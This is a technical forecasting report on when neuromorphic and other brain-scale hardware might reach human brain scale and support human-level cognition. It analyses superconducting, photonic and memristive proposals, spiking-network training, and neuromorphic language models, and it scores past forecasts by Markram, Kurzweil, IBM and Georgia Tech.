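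Several of the researchers left the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to found a company, Great Sky. In March 2026 the company announced that it had built complete neural networks that process over 60 million video frames a second, but it didn't say how many neurons they have. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) reports a test on data from fusion research. The technology has therefore moved beyond single synapses, but the public figures don't show how far.

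### The ten-year forecast

The forecast comes from the same team. Shainline, Primavera and Chiles, now all at Great Sky, wrote the section on this technology in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025). They plan to start with a chip that has 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, and later to fit a million neurons and a billion synapses on a wafer. They forecast that systems of many wafers will bring "profound new computational capabilities" within ten years, or by about 2035.

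They do not promise a full brain by then. At their density, 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 wafers, and 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100,000. The machine needs both, so the larger number applies.

Their example of a large system has 10 billion neurons and needs about 10,000 wafers. They expect it to fit into a cube 2 metres on a side, use a megawatt or less and run more than 100,000 times faster than the brain. Ten such cubes, or about 100,000 wafers, would have enough synapses for a whole brain. At $20,000 per wafer, the wafers would cost about $2 billion, so cost alone would not rule the machine out.

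The early targets have moved little. In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018) calculated that 8,100 neurons and about 330,000 synapses would fit on one square centimetre. Seven years later, a chip of about that size was still the first step on the roadmap.

Smaller features won't shorten the path much, because physics limits how small many of the devices can be. A billion synapses per wafer is about 14,000 per square millimetre, compared with 3.9 million per square millimetre on Loihi 2. The technology would therefore increase speed at the expense of storage, although neuromorphic machines are already fast and short of storage.

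Fitting even a million neurons on a wafer requires stacking circuits in several planes. Primavera and Shainline estimate that each synapse will be about 30 micrometres wide and that a wafer will need eight planes of Josephson circuits and at least five of waveguides. A full billion synapses of that width would fill about 13 planes. At the time, laboratories had made two planes of junctions. Adding more planes should be easier than it is with silicon transistors, because factories can deposit the materials below 180°C.

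The harder step is to make all the parts on one wafer. The planned process combines silicon transistors and light sources, superconducting amplifiers, waveguides, photon detectors and Josephson circuits. Josephson junctions produce signals of about a thousandth of a volt, but a light source needs about one volt. In an experiment that Primavera and Shainline describe, an amplifier raised the signal enough to drive a light source, but the light source was on a separate chip and flashed only 10,000 times a second. Silicon light sources had also converted only about a millionth of the electrical energy into light.

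Outside researchers see similar problems. *Pattern recognition with superconducting wirelet neurons* (2026) lists wiring, power lines and heat among the obstacles to connecting thousands or millions of Josephson-junction neurons.

The developers' energy comparison also needs a correction. In the roadmap, they calculate that their networks use about 400 times less energy per operation than a GPU, even after including a factor of 500 for cooling. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the GPU reads a new number from DRAM for every operation. If the GPU used each number for 100 operations, as GPUs often can, the advantage would shrink to about sixfold.

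### Keeping the machine at 4 kelvin

The circuits have to stay at about 4 kelvin, or −269°C. The minimum refrigeration power for each watt of heat is

(T_room − T_cold) / T_cold

which comes to 74 watts for a room at 300 kelvin. The best large refrigerators use less than 400 watts, and Primavera and Shainline assume 1,000 for smaller ones. Commercial systems can already remove 10 kilowatts at 4.4 kelvin, so cooling probably won't prevent a brain-scale count or real-time brain scale.

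A compact brain-scale machine is out of reach for this technology. If the machine is limited to 200 watts and its refrigerator needs 1,000 watts to remove each watt of heat, the cold circuits and any heat leaking in from the room can total only 0.2 watts. The volume is even further from its limit. At the standard thickness, 100,000 wafers contain about 5,500 litres of silicon, while the suggested limit for the whole machine is 15 litres.

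### Three-dimensional electronic-photonic circuits

Yoo and colleagues want to use electronics for short connections and light for long ones. Each layer of their stack would have transistors at the bottom, with memristive or ferroelectric synapses in the wiring above. Some neurons would also have light detectors and a laser less than a micrometre across. Many colours of light could share one waveguide, and vertical optical channels would carry them between layers. Each channel could replace hundreds of metal vias.

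They expect the result to approach the brain's performance, its efficiency and its density, which they give as 100 billion neurons in 3 litres. They don't say how many layers this would take or when anyone might build it. Their measurements are of separate parts.

| Part | Measured | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Versions made from off-the-shelf parts and in commercial foundries spike as simulations predict | A nanoscale version that uses less than 1 fJ per spike, or about 10 fJ to reach more than 80 targets |
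| Synapse | Ionic devices write in 20 nanoseconds and store over 6 bits | Dense layers of synapses that learn on every wafer |
| Vertical optical channel | Working channels in silicon | Hundreds or thousands of colours in each channel |
| Whole machine | None | Density and efficiency approaching the brain's |

The two columns differ greatly. The most advanced circuits built from lasers that act as spiking neurons have a few neurons, according to the chapter on these lasers in the roadmap by Brunner and colleagues.

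Energy per spike also leaves out idle power. Primavera and Shainline give a typical light detector a leakage current of 1 nanoampere at 1 volt. If all 86 billion neurons had the two detectors in Yoo and colleagues' design, the detectors would draw 172 watts in the dark. Lasers could draw more, because the smallest ones need around a microampere before they start to emit. Keeping one ready in every neuron would take about 86 kilowatts at 1 volt. The design can avoid this only if few neurons have lasers or if the lasers switch off completely between spikes.

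The lasers are the main manufacturing problem because they need crystals such as indium phosphide, whose atoms don't line up with silicon's, so growing one on the other creates defects. Factories can bond finished pieces instead, but Primavera and Shainline consider the available methods cumbersome for the million light sources per wafer that a brain-scale system would need.

Using light only for long connections is still sensible because it avoids giving every synapse its own light detector, which is one reason the superconducting design takes up so much area. This makes the proposal more plausible than it would seem from the measured results alone, but it isn't enough to forecast a date.

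### How much to discount such forecasts

A forecaster should start from the largest array anyone has made, because the best single device is weak evidence about a machine with trillions of them. Going from NeuRRAM's 3 million memristors to 10¹⁴ takes 25 doublings. Using more chips could provide some of those doublings, but reaching 10¹⁴ that way alone would take 33 million NeuRRAM chips, which is far too many, so most of the growth has to come from denser arrays.

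Yield figures should also come from whole arrays. The best yield that Primavera and Shainline report for photon detectors is 99.7%. At that yield, a wafer with a billion synapses would have 3 million dead ones, which a neural network might tolerate. But the superconducting design also has to power many circuits in series from one line, and a single break could disable all of them.

The next question is whether a commercial factory can make the complete device. Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips* reports that in December 2026 Great Sky and imec agreed to develop proof-of-concept chips with superconducting circuits and commercial silicon transistors. imec already has a superconducting process for 300-millimetre wafers and has invested in Great Sky. This is good evidence that the technology is advancing, but it also means that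 the combined factory process does not exist yet.

| Proposal | Largest demonstration | Published yield | Factory production | Developers' date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memristive synapses | About 3 million devices on a chip | Varies by device, none for a brain-scale array | Resistive layers added to foundry-made chips | None |
| Superconducting optoelectronic networks | Complete networks of undisclosed size | 99.7% for detectors alone | Proof-of-concept work began in December 2026 | Multi-wafer systems by about 2035 |
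| Electronic-photonic circuits | Separate neurons, synapses and optical channels | None for a complete circuit | Some neurons made in foundries, without the proposed nanolasers | None |

The forecaster should look up how long similar devices took to get from the laboratory to volume production. Phase-change memory is a useful example because engineers have also proposed using it for artificial synapses. It stores data as the resistance of a material that switches between glassy and crystalline states when heated. Neale, Nelson and Moore described a 256-bit array in the magazine Electronics in September 1970. Samsung announced production of a 512-megabit chip in September 2009, 39 years later. Intel began selling a two-layer, 128-gigabit memory of this type in 2017, but announced in 2022 that it was closing the business. A new kind of memory can reach the market and still lose to cheaper flash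 and DRAM.

Phase-change memory was unusually slow to develop. Stacked flash took only about six years, from Toshiba's presentation in 2007 to Samsung's mass production in 2013, but it relied mostly on materials and tools that memory factories already had. The superconducting and electronic-photonic proposals both need several new materials to work together, so they are more like phase-change memory than stacked flash.

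A delay of six years from the 2022 synapse chip would put volume production of superconducting networks in 2028, and a delay of 39 years would put it in 2061. The developers' date of 2035 allows 13 years, which could be enough for a first multi-wafer system, but a brain-scale machine would still need 100,000 wafers. For dates before 2040, a forecaster can reasonably give the three proposals a combined probability of a few percent and base the rest of the estimate on silicon and DRAM. A working wafer with a million superconducting neurons, made in a commercial factory and with a published yield, would be a good reason to raise that probability.

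## Judging when brain-scale hardware could support human-level cognition

A newly built machine with 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses would have 375 terabytes of empty synaptic memory. To get useful behaviour from it, the builders would need a wiring pattern, a strength for each synapse, a rule for changing those strengths, and experience for the rule to learn from. They could fill the memory with random values and still claim a brain-scale count of neurons and synapses, but the machine would do nothing recognisable as thinking.

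The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is 500,000 times less than the machine's memory. It can only hold rules for growing a brain, and experience has to supply much of the rest. The rules may be fairly compact, but nobody knows them. A machine that learned from experience like a person, at the brain's speed, would need about 20 years, and running it faster would help only if its surroundings were a simulation that also ran faster.

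### Spaun and the claim that theory was ahead

Eliasmith argued in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015) that theory "currently outstrips application" and that slow computers were the main obstacle to better brain models. He expected convincing artificial minds within fifty years.

Eliasmith's main evidence was Spaun, a brain model his group published in 2012. It has about 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, an eye that sees images of digits and an arm that draws its answers. It performs eight tasks, including recognising digits, copying handwriting and counting. He reported that his group had tested several of the model's critical assumptions separately and found that they scaled well. The group couldn't combine full-scale versions of the parts because no available computer was fast enough, but he expected neuromorphic hardware to solve this soon.

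Spaun's designers set most of the model's connections with a method called the Neural Engineering Framework, rather than copying the wiring from a brain scan. A researcher writes down the calculation that a group of neurons should perform, and a program solves for the connection strengths that come closest to it. Adding neurons mainly makes each calculation more precise, and the designers have to add most new abilities themselves.

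The hardware has since become available. By 2019, SpiNNaker had room for a billion neurons, 400 times as many as Spaun, and Hala Point followed in 2024. No brain model with close to a human range of abilities has appeared on either machine. If theory had been ahead of hardware, as Eliasmith claimed, the extra capacity should have led to much more capable models. Few groups build models like Spaun, so lack of effort may explain some of the delay, but the absence of such models is still evidence against his claim.

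Eliasmith also doubted that scaling up backpropagation would be enough. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. Most of AI's progress since 2015 has come from doing this on a larger scale.

### Hill's objection

The philosopher Daniela Hill wrote a commentary on the essay. Hill, in *Future Games* (2015), turned its reasoning into a formal argument. T means that we have sophisticated technology, B that we have biologically inspired hardware, and M that we can build brain-like models for artificial agents:

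¬(T → M)
M → (T ∧ B)
therefore (T ∧ B) → M

The first line is meant to express that technology (T) alone isn't enough. The second makes technology and biologically inspired hardware (B) necessary for brain-like models (M), but it doesn't follow that they are sufficient, as the conclusion claims. A car needs an engine and wheels, for example, but those parts alone don't make a car. If T and B are true and M is false, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

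Hill did not think Eliasmith argued like this. She used the reconstruction to show that something might be missing from his list. She also pointed out that large research budgets may produce no real progress. She added that he had offered no criterion for telling a mind from a machine that merely convinces people it has one.

In *Mind Games* (2015), Eliasmith replied to Hill's charge that his argument was circular. He correctly pointed out that it is a non sequitur instead, since the conclusion does not appear among the premises, but this hardly helps the argument. He then offered a valid version: if we have a good theory and the technology to implement it, we can build a minded agent; we have a good theory and will have the technology within 50 years; so we will be able to build one. But he thought formal logic was the wrong test for his essay, which had collected evidence to make the conclusion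 likely rather than certain.

The valid version of the argument depends on whether the theory is good enough. Hill's objection still has force against this version, because Eliasmith's original essay concedes that some of the necessary methods were probably not yet available. A forecaster who predicts human-level cognition from a hardware date alone makes the same mistake as the argument in Hill's reconstruction.

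Her question about minds matters less for forecasting, because a human-level neuromorphic system is defined there as one that can perform the tasks. Eliasmith agreed that there could be more to a mind than behaviour, but expected most people to judge machines by what they do.

### Copying the brain

The missing contents could be taken from a real brain, and the fruit fly is the best case so far. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of a whole adult fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Researchers turned the map into a network of integrate-and-fire neurons. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding. It also reproduced parts of the grooming circuit. A good wiring map can therefore reproduce some functions even with very simple neurons, but the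 model covered only a few circuits and did not learn.

Maps of mammalian brains cover only small pieces. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A map of a similar volume of human cortex, published in 2024, has about 150 million synapses and required 1.4 petabytes of images. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it in the same way would produce about 1.7 million petabytes.

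The two simulations with human neuron counts weren't built from such maps, so neither contains the wiring of a particular person's brain. Lu and colleagues worked from brain scans, which show connections between regions but not between single cells. Feng and colleagues could generate synapses from rules.

More data may not be enough either. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where brain and AI researchers thought the field already had massive datasets but needed theories to make sense of them. A wiring map is a snapshot, so it doesn't show the rules by which synapses change. The report also proposes that general intelligence requires a body that interacts with the world, though a body may not be sufficient, because every agreed example of general intelligence has one. This is weak support, since all those examples also evolved and are made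 of cells, and nobody concludes that AI must evolve or be made of cells.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Unless mapping the brain's wiring becomes vastly cheaper, hardware with enough neurons and synapses will probably exist long before anyone has a human wiring map to load into it.

### Why spiking networks are hard to train

The other way is to train a network on data, as developers of conventional AI do. Backpropagation uses the chain rule. To find how the error L depends on a connection's strength w, it multiplies the effects along the path:

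dL/dw = (dL/dS) × (dS/dV) × (dV/dw)

V is the neuron's voltage and S is its output. In a spiking neuron, S is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. A small change in voltage almost never changes the output, so the middle term is zero except at the threshold, where it is infinite. The product is therefore usually zero, and the training program can't use it to determine which way to adjust the connection.

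A surrogate gradient replaces the middle term with a smooth bump centred on the threshold θ, for example

dS/dV ≈ 1 / (1 + β|V − θ|)²

where β sets how narrow the bump is. The network still produces ordinary spikes when it runs. Only the training calculation treats a neuron just below its threshold as though it had nearly fired. The resulting gradient is wrong in a strict sense, but networks trained with it learn well. The choice of bump may not matter much. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) used gradients to rank the layers of vision networks by their sensitivity to lower precision, and different bumps gave nearly the same order.

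Event-based backpropagation avoids the approximation by asking when a spike occurs instead of whether it does. A neuron spikes at the time t when its voltage reaches the threshold, and that time shifts smoothly as a connection changes:

dt/dw = −(∂V/∂w) / (∂V/∂t)

This gives exact gradients, and errors need to travel backwards only at spike times, which suits event-driven chips. But the formula breaks down when the voltage only just touches the threshold, because ∂V/∂t is close to zero there. It also doesn't show how to adjust the weights of a neuron that never fires.

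*Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) reports the first use of this training method on the chip. In many earlier experiments, the neuromorphic chip ran the network while a conventional computer calculated the gradients. *Efficient Event-based Delay Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to learn the delays between neurons.

Neither method has made spiking neurons practical for the largest models. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that training at that scale needs precise signals and calculations that a GPU can do in parallel. A spiking neuron's voltage depends on its previous value and resets after each spike, so the GPU must compute the steps in order. Developers of large spiking models therefore often train the network with whole-number outputs instead of spikes, and each number becomes a series of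 spikes only when the model runs on a suitable chip.

### Language models on neuromorphic chips

Developers have now tried neuromorphic approaches with language models. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a small model to Intel's chip. Pan and colleagues converted Alibaba's Qwen3-4B into a larger model that can run on spikes. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) tests a spiking model on an ordinary GPU. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran IBM's Granite model on a rack of 288 NorthPole chips, which are a borderline case of neuromorphic hardware.

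| Work | Parameters | Average accuracy | Energy | Source of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abreu and colleagues | 370 million | 39.6, against 41.1 for a similar transformer and 51.1 for a 500-million-parameter Qwen model | 405 mJ per token, against 719–785 on a small GPU | Estimate from a preliminary implementation |
| *SymbolicLight V1* | 194 million | – | 2,848 mJ per token, against 905 for a GPT-2 model of similar size | Rough measurement, both on a GPU |
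| Pan and colleagues | 5 billion | 66.3, against 69.6 for Qwen3-4B | 46.5–48.1% less power than an ordinary 8-bit design | Simulated chip |
| DeBole and colleagues | 8 billion | Training at 4 bits can match the 16-bit original | About 1,000 mJ per token | Rack power divided by output |

The Loihi 2 result is the most direct comparison between a neuromorphic chip and a GPU, but it is less impressive than it looks. Four of the six accuracy tests offer four answer choices and the other two offer two, so random guessing would average 33.3. The Loihi model scores only 6 points above that, while the Qwen model scores 18 above. Part of Qwen's lead comes from better training rather than its slightly larger size.

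Abreu and colleagues also compared an 8-bit model on Loihi with 16-bit models on the GPU. Moving the weights takes much of the energy when a GPU serves one user, so an 8-bit GPU version might remove most of Loihi's twofold saving. The comparison assumes one user at a time, which is realistic for a phone or robot, but a data centre processes many requests together and reads each weight once for all of them. Long prompts show the benefit of this sharing, because a GPU can process many of their tokens at once. When the models read long prompts, an H100 used as little as 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 on Loihi.

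Making the model sparser could restore the advantage. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) estimates that a version with fewer active neurons would use 5.4 times less energy than the dense version on Loihi 2 to generate text, and 3.5 times less to process prompts.

Pan and colleagues got much closer to the accuracy of a good conventional model. Converting the language model took only about 4,700 GPU-hours because it inherited most of its knowledge from Qwen. It kept 95% of Qwen's average score but lost more on hard mathematics. Its best version scored 43 on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 73 for Qwen's reasoning model. The team attributes this larger loss to a shortage of difficult training examples. Spike coding is probably not the cause, since switching to it lowered accuracy by only 0.69%.

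The model's biggest measured speedup was on GPUs, where it produced its first word ten times sooner than Qwen with an input of 4 million tokens. This speedup came from using less computation to look back over the text, and spikes didn't contribute to it either.

*SpikingBrain* (2025), the predecessor of the 5-billion-parameter model, reached 76 billion parameters and was trained on non-NVIDIA GPUs. But size alone doesn't make spiking models competitive. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) presents a spiking language model with 1.3 billion parameters and states that it did not aim to beat conventional low-precision models on accuracy.

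### How researchers calculate the energy savings

Most claims about the efficiency of spiking language models are based on a short calculation. *SpikeBill* (2026) examined 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models and found none that measured energy on neuromorphic hardware. Only one included the energy used to read memory.

The usual calculation assumes that a conventional network uses 4.6 picojoules (pJ) of energy to multiply and add for each input, while a spiking network only adds, using 0.9 pJ per spike. Suppose the network runs for four time steps and each neuron fires in a fifth of them. Each input then produces an average of 0.8 spikes, which use 0.72 pJ, so the spiking network appears to use 6.4 times less energy. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) uses this kind of estimate and describes it as theoretical and meant for comparing trends.

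If both networks fetch a weight from memory each time they use it, the spiking network's energy saving falls from 6.4-fold to 1.4-fold. *STEP* (2025) puts reading from a 16-megabyte cache at 3.12 pJ per bit, or about 25 pJ for an 8-bit weight, which brings the conventional network to about 30 pJ per input and the spiking one to 21 pJ. The spiking network must also keep storing its neurons' voltages. With memory included, *STEP* found that a spiking transformer used more energy than a conventional one that used low-precision numbers.

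Neuromorphic chips read from small memories beside each core, which takes less energy than reading from a large cache, but spiking networks still need a low firing rate to save energy. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues, who found savings only under strict conditions, such as firing in less than 6.4% of time steps over a window of 5 to 10 steps. Simulations of specialised chips can be more favourable. In the work on vision networks, the spiking versions used 2.6 to 4.5 times less energy than conventional ones.

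*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) took measurements on real chips and found that SpiNNaker2 used less energy and ran faster than conventional processors while the network was running. But loading the network onto the chip and reading out the results took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the conventional processors. This matters less for a machine that loads a network once and runs it for months.

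### Mishra's three barriers

Mishra's *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) argues that conventional computers face three barriers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. All three concern the resources needed to simulate a brain.

The communication barrier comes from geometry. A brain's connections run in three dimensions, while a chip is flat, so more messages have to squeeze through the middle. For N neurons with F connections each, Mishra derives an overhead that grows at least as fast as

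N^(1/6) × F

and puts it at 4.6 million extra data movements per neuron per time step. This contains an arithmetic mistake. The sixth root of 86 billion is 66, not 660, so the result should be about 460,000. Even that number means little, because the formula describes how the overhead grows and leaves out an unknown constant. The wafer designs by Kumar and colleagues also had far more wiring than they needed, because neurons fire so slowly.

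The second barrier is memory bandwidth. Mishra assumes one spike per neuron per second, 7,000 connections per neuron and 8 bytes for each update, which comes to 4.8 petabytes a second, about 1,400 times what an H100 can read. A cluster of 1,400 GPUs is small by current standards, but scattered reads may reach only 1–10% of full speed, which would raise the number of GPUs needed to between 14,000 and 140,000. At 700 watts each, they would draw 10 to 100 megawatts. This is expensive, but DeBole and colleagues cite projections of single AI data centres that need a gigawatt. Their own rack reads 3.7 petabytes a second on 30 kilowatts, but it has only about 65 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so holding 375 terabytes would take about 5,800 such racks.

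Energy is the third barrier. Mishra compares 60 pJ per operation on an H100 with 0.2 pJ in the brain, a 300-fold difference. The 60 pJ figure is based on a rate of about 10¹³ operations a second, which is roughly a hundred times too low for that GPU. Katti and colleagues' figure for the same chip is about 0.2 pJ at low precision, and the NorthPole rack's is 0.26 pJ. The gap in arithmetic has therefore nearly closed, but a large gap remains in memory access. At Mishra's 640 pJ for each read from DRAM, 10¹⁴ reads a second would take 64 kilowatts, over 3,000 times the brain's power. That rules out a compact machine of this design, but it is only about as much as two of IBM's racks use.

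The barriers therefore make simulating a brain on GPUs wasteful, but not necessarily impossible. Mishra accepts this and says the analysis doesn't cover other paths to AGI, such as scaling up today's language models, so the paper's title overstates its argument.

AI on conventional chips has taken one of those other paths. As of late 2026, it can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and work for long periods with little supervision. It does this without simulating a brain, so the difficulty of simulating one is weak evidence of how far such systems can go.

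The brain has no clear energy advantage over language models in producing language. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the two by energy per token. People talk at 100 to 300 words a minute, or about 3 to 10 tokens a second, so a 20-watt brain uses 2 to 6 joules per token. Some models use less than that on an ordinary GPU.

### What each side can still maintain

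Supporters of brain-inspired computing can argue that brains keep learning throughout life and need less energy to learn than language models do. Language models need long, expensive training, and their connections then stay fixed while people use them. Fellous and colleagues note that attempts to let models keep learning tend to damage what they learned earlier, whereas people add memories every day with little interference. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took about 10²⁵ operations. Even at 1 pJ per operation, that would take about 800 times the energy a brain uses in its first 20 years. Fine-tuning takes 0.1–1% as many operations, but the model loses some of its general knowledge.

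Advocates of neuromorphic hardware can argue that today's AI depends on data centres that process many users' requests together, while an animal has to handle a single stream of noisy events as they happen. An event-driven chip would suit a robot that must react quickly and learn from its surroundings on a few watts. So far, this argument supports building better robots and phones more than building a brain-scale machine.

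Supporters of conventional chips can reply that continual learning is mainly a software problem. An algorithm that lets a network learn throughout its life would probably run on GPUs first, because most researchers already use them. A specialized chip might run it more efficiently, but the advance wouldn't depend on the chip.

Developers could also move a capable conventional model onto neuromorphic hardware without needing a brain-scale machine. The 370-million-parameter model takes about 24 Loihi 2 chips. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would take about 65,000 chips, or 56 Hala Points, drawing at most about 150 kilowatts. It would need extra memory for long conversations, and the links between chips might slow it down, but its weights would take up less than 1% of a brain-scale machine's memory.

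Moving conventional AI software onto neuromorphic hardware is the most plausible route to a human-level neuromorphic system. The date of such a system therefore depends more on progress in that software, and on whether developers have a reason to move it, than on when hardware reaches 86 billion neurons. A clear energy saving would give them a reason. To demonstrate one, they would have to compare the energy a neuromorphic chip uses to run a useful language model with the energy a GPU uses to run an equally accurate model at the same precision.

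## Scoring earlier forecasts and roadmaps

Only one of five prominent forecasts of brain-scale machines has passed its final deadline, and it failed. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in 2008 that he could model a complete human brain within ten years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's date is 2029, and Eliasmith's is about 2065. The other two forecasts, from IBM and Georgia Tech, have no date. Enough has happened since they were made to test the assumptions behind all five.

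### Simulating a brain on a supercomputer

Markram directed Blue Brain, a project to copy brain tissue in software on an IBM supercomputer. By 2008 it had modelled a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses, dividing each neuron into about 400 compartments. In *Out of the Blue*, Lehrer (2008) reports that Markram expected a complete rat brain in two years and a complete human brain on a single machine in ten years or less. The human-brain forecast assumed that computing speed would keep growing exponentially and that energy efficiency would improve. Markram also said the computer would be talking to us in ten years.

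He had been far more cautious in 2006, when he said the project "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. In 2009 he told a conference "we can do it in 10 years" (The NESS, 2009), which moved the deadline from 2018 to 2019. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recalls that this promise spread around the world.

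The assumption did not support the date. Going from 10,000 neurons to 86 billion takes 23 doublings, or one every five months for ten years. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would grow only about 100-fold in that time, enough for a million neurons. A bigger machine could have made up part of the difference. But simulating one column on Blue Brain's computer took 22.8 trillion operations a second, so simulating a human brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10²⁰, roughly 100 times what El Capitan can do today.

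Markram estimated that simulating a human brain would need about 500 petabytes of data, over 1,300 times the 375 terabytes for a simple brain-scale machine. He also estimated that electricity for a simulation on 2008 chips would cost $3 billion a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 3.4 gigawatts of continuous power. Even so, he told Lehrer that the model could already scale up, saying, "What is holding us back now are the computers."

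The project's own history is evidence against this. Published measurements of ion channels, the proteins that let current into and out of a neuron, were so inconsistent that the team had to repeat them with a robot. Those data were for one column of a two-week-old rat's brain, and a whole human brain would need far more.

The deadline passed without a human brain model, as ArtsJournal's *Ten Years Ago A Neuroscientist Said He Could Build A Human Brain* noted. Blue Brain's best-known later result, published in 2015, was a simulated piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, while a rat's whole brain has about 200 million. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons in 2022, but they modeled each one with a single equation instead of 400 compartments. The cognitive half of the forecast failed too. Computers now hold fluent conversations, but they use language models that don't simulate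 a brain.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil similarly predicted that by 2029 brain scans would be detailed enough to produce simulations with human-level intelligence, so accurate that people would consider them real persons. He assumed that scanning and computing would both keep improving exponentially.

The scanning half of Kurzweil's forecast will almost certainly fail. The largest detailed map of human cortex, from 2024, covers about a millionth of the brain, so mapping the rest by 2029 would mean doubling the mapped volume every three months. Human-level machine intelligence by 2029 is much more plausible, but it would come from AI that doesn't copy a brain. If that happens, a scorer should record that Kurzweil got the date right but the method wrong.

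Neither forecast required neuromorphic hardware, so even a success would have said little about when a neuromorphic machine will reach brain scale.

### Building one from neuromorphic chips

Modha led IBM's work on neuromorphic chips, including TrueNorth. According to Piore's *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain*, Modha was confident around 2013 that such chips could form a system on the scale of a human brain using only 100 times the brain's power, or about 2 kilowatts. IBM's formal goal was stricter. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* describes it as a shoebox-sized machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would run on 1 kilowatt. IBM said in 2014 that tiled chips would "eventually" reach 100 trillion synapses.

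Matching the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 TrueNorth chips, each with 256 million synapses. At 65 milliwatts each, the chips alone would use 25 kilowatts, or about 1,300 times the brain's power. Modha also planned a rack of 4,096 chips with 4 billion neurons and 1 trillion synapses. It would draw about 4 kilowatts, with the chips using less than a tenth of that. A hundred such racks would have enough synapses for a brain and would draw 400 kilowatts, 20,000 times as much as a brain.

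IBM does not appear to have built any of these racks. CIO's *IBM is creating larger brain-mimicking computers* describes a 16-chip system, and the largest reported since has 64 chips, with about 1/6,000 of the synapses in IBM's goal. Later machines from other builders haven't closed the gap either. Scaled up to 100 trillion synapses, Hala Point would draw about 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times the brain's power. Modha's claim is still unmet by a factor of about 1,000, but it had no deadline, so it can't strictly be counted as failed.

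Piore also reports that the chips would be 10 million times more energy efficient than the computers of the day. The baseline was a simulation of 530 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that ran about 1,500 times slower than real time on a conventional supercomputer. Running it at the brain's speed would have required about 12 gigawatts. This baseline is weak because software and conventional chips both improve, as Lu and colleagues' much faster simulation showed.

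Modha gave no date for human-level cognition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Piore that the hardware would be useless without a learning algorithm to set the strengths of its synapses. He compared it to building a car engine before working out how to make and use an explosion. AI's progress over the next decade largely supported his view, since it came through better training methods on ordinary GPUs. IBM's early prototype could learn to play Pong, but a comparison of large systems in *BrainFreeze* shows that TrueNorth itself can't change its synapses while it runs.

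Hasler and Marr (2013), engineers at Georgia Tech, offered a more detailed plan in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*. They concluded that a machine the size of the human brain was "technically within our grasp", but didn't say when anyone would build it. They proposed analog chips in which each synapse is a single floating-gate transistor, the kind that flash memory then used. The charge trapped in the transistor sets the synapse's strength, and the same transistor does the calculation.

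Their estimate starts from an existing process with 350-nanometre features, which could fit about 8 neurons on a square millimetre. They assumed each halving of feature size would quadruple the density. At 10 nanometres that gives about 9,800 neurons per square millimetre, or nearly 4 million on a chip of 400 square millimetres. They rounded this down to 3 million and calculated that a brain would need 300,000 chips. Stacked 30 to a package, with 100 packages on each board, these would fill 100 boards. The chips would cost about $20 million.

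Hasler and Marr's 300,000 chips, with 3 million neurons each, would have 900 billion neurons, nine times their stated target of 100 billion. They switch between a brain with 10¹² neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron and one with 10¹¹ neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron. Both have 10¹⁵ synapses, so the chip count makes sense if synapses take up most of the space on each chip.

Communication could also take more power than they allowed. They budgeted 1 watt for signals between distant chips on a board. At 2 nanojoules per message, that is enough for only 0.05% of their 10¹² spikes a second. In the 2017 wafer design, however, each neuron has about 100 long-range targets, so nearly every spike would have to leave its chip. Sending even one message per spike would take 2 kilowatts.

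No one has built the machine, and two of the assumptions behind it have held up poorly. Hasler and Marr thought industry would very likely produce a 10-nanometre floating-gate device. Flash makers switched to stacked cells before flat cells became that small. This made flash much denser than the roadmap required, but a stack of cells that share one channel doesn't work like a flat array of separate synapses.

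The other assumption was that digital chips were close to a limit, which Hasler and Marr put at about 6 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and addition. An H100 now uses well under 1 picojoule.

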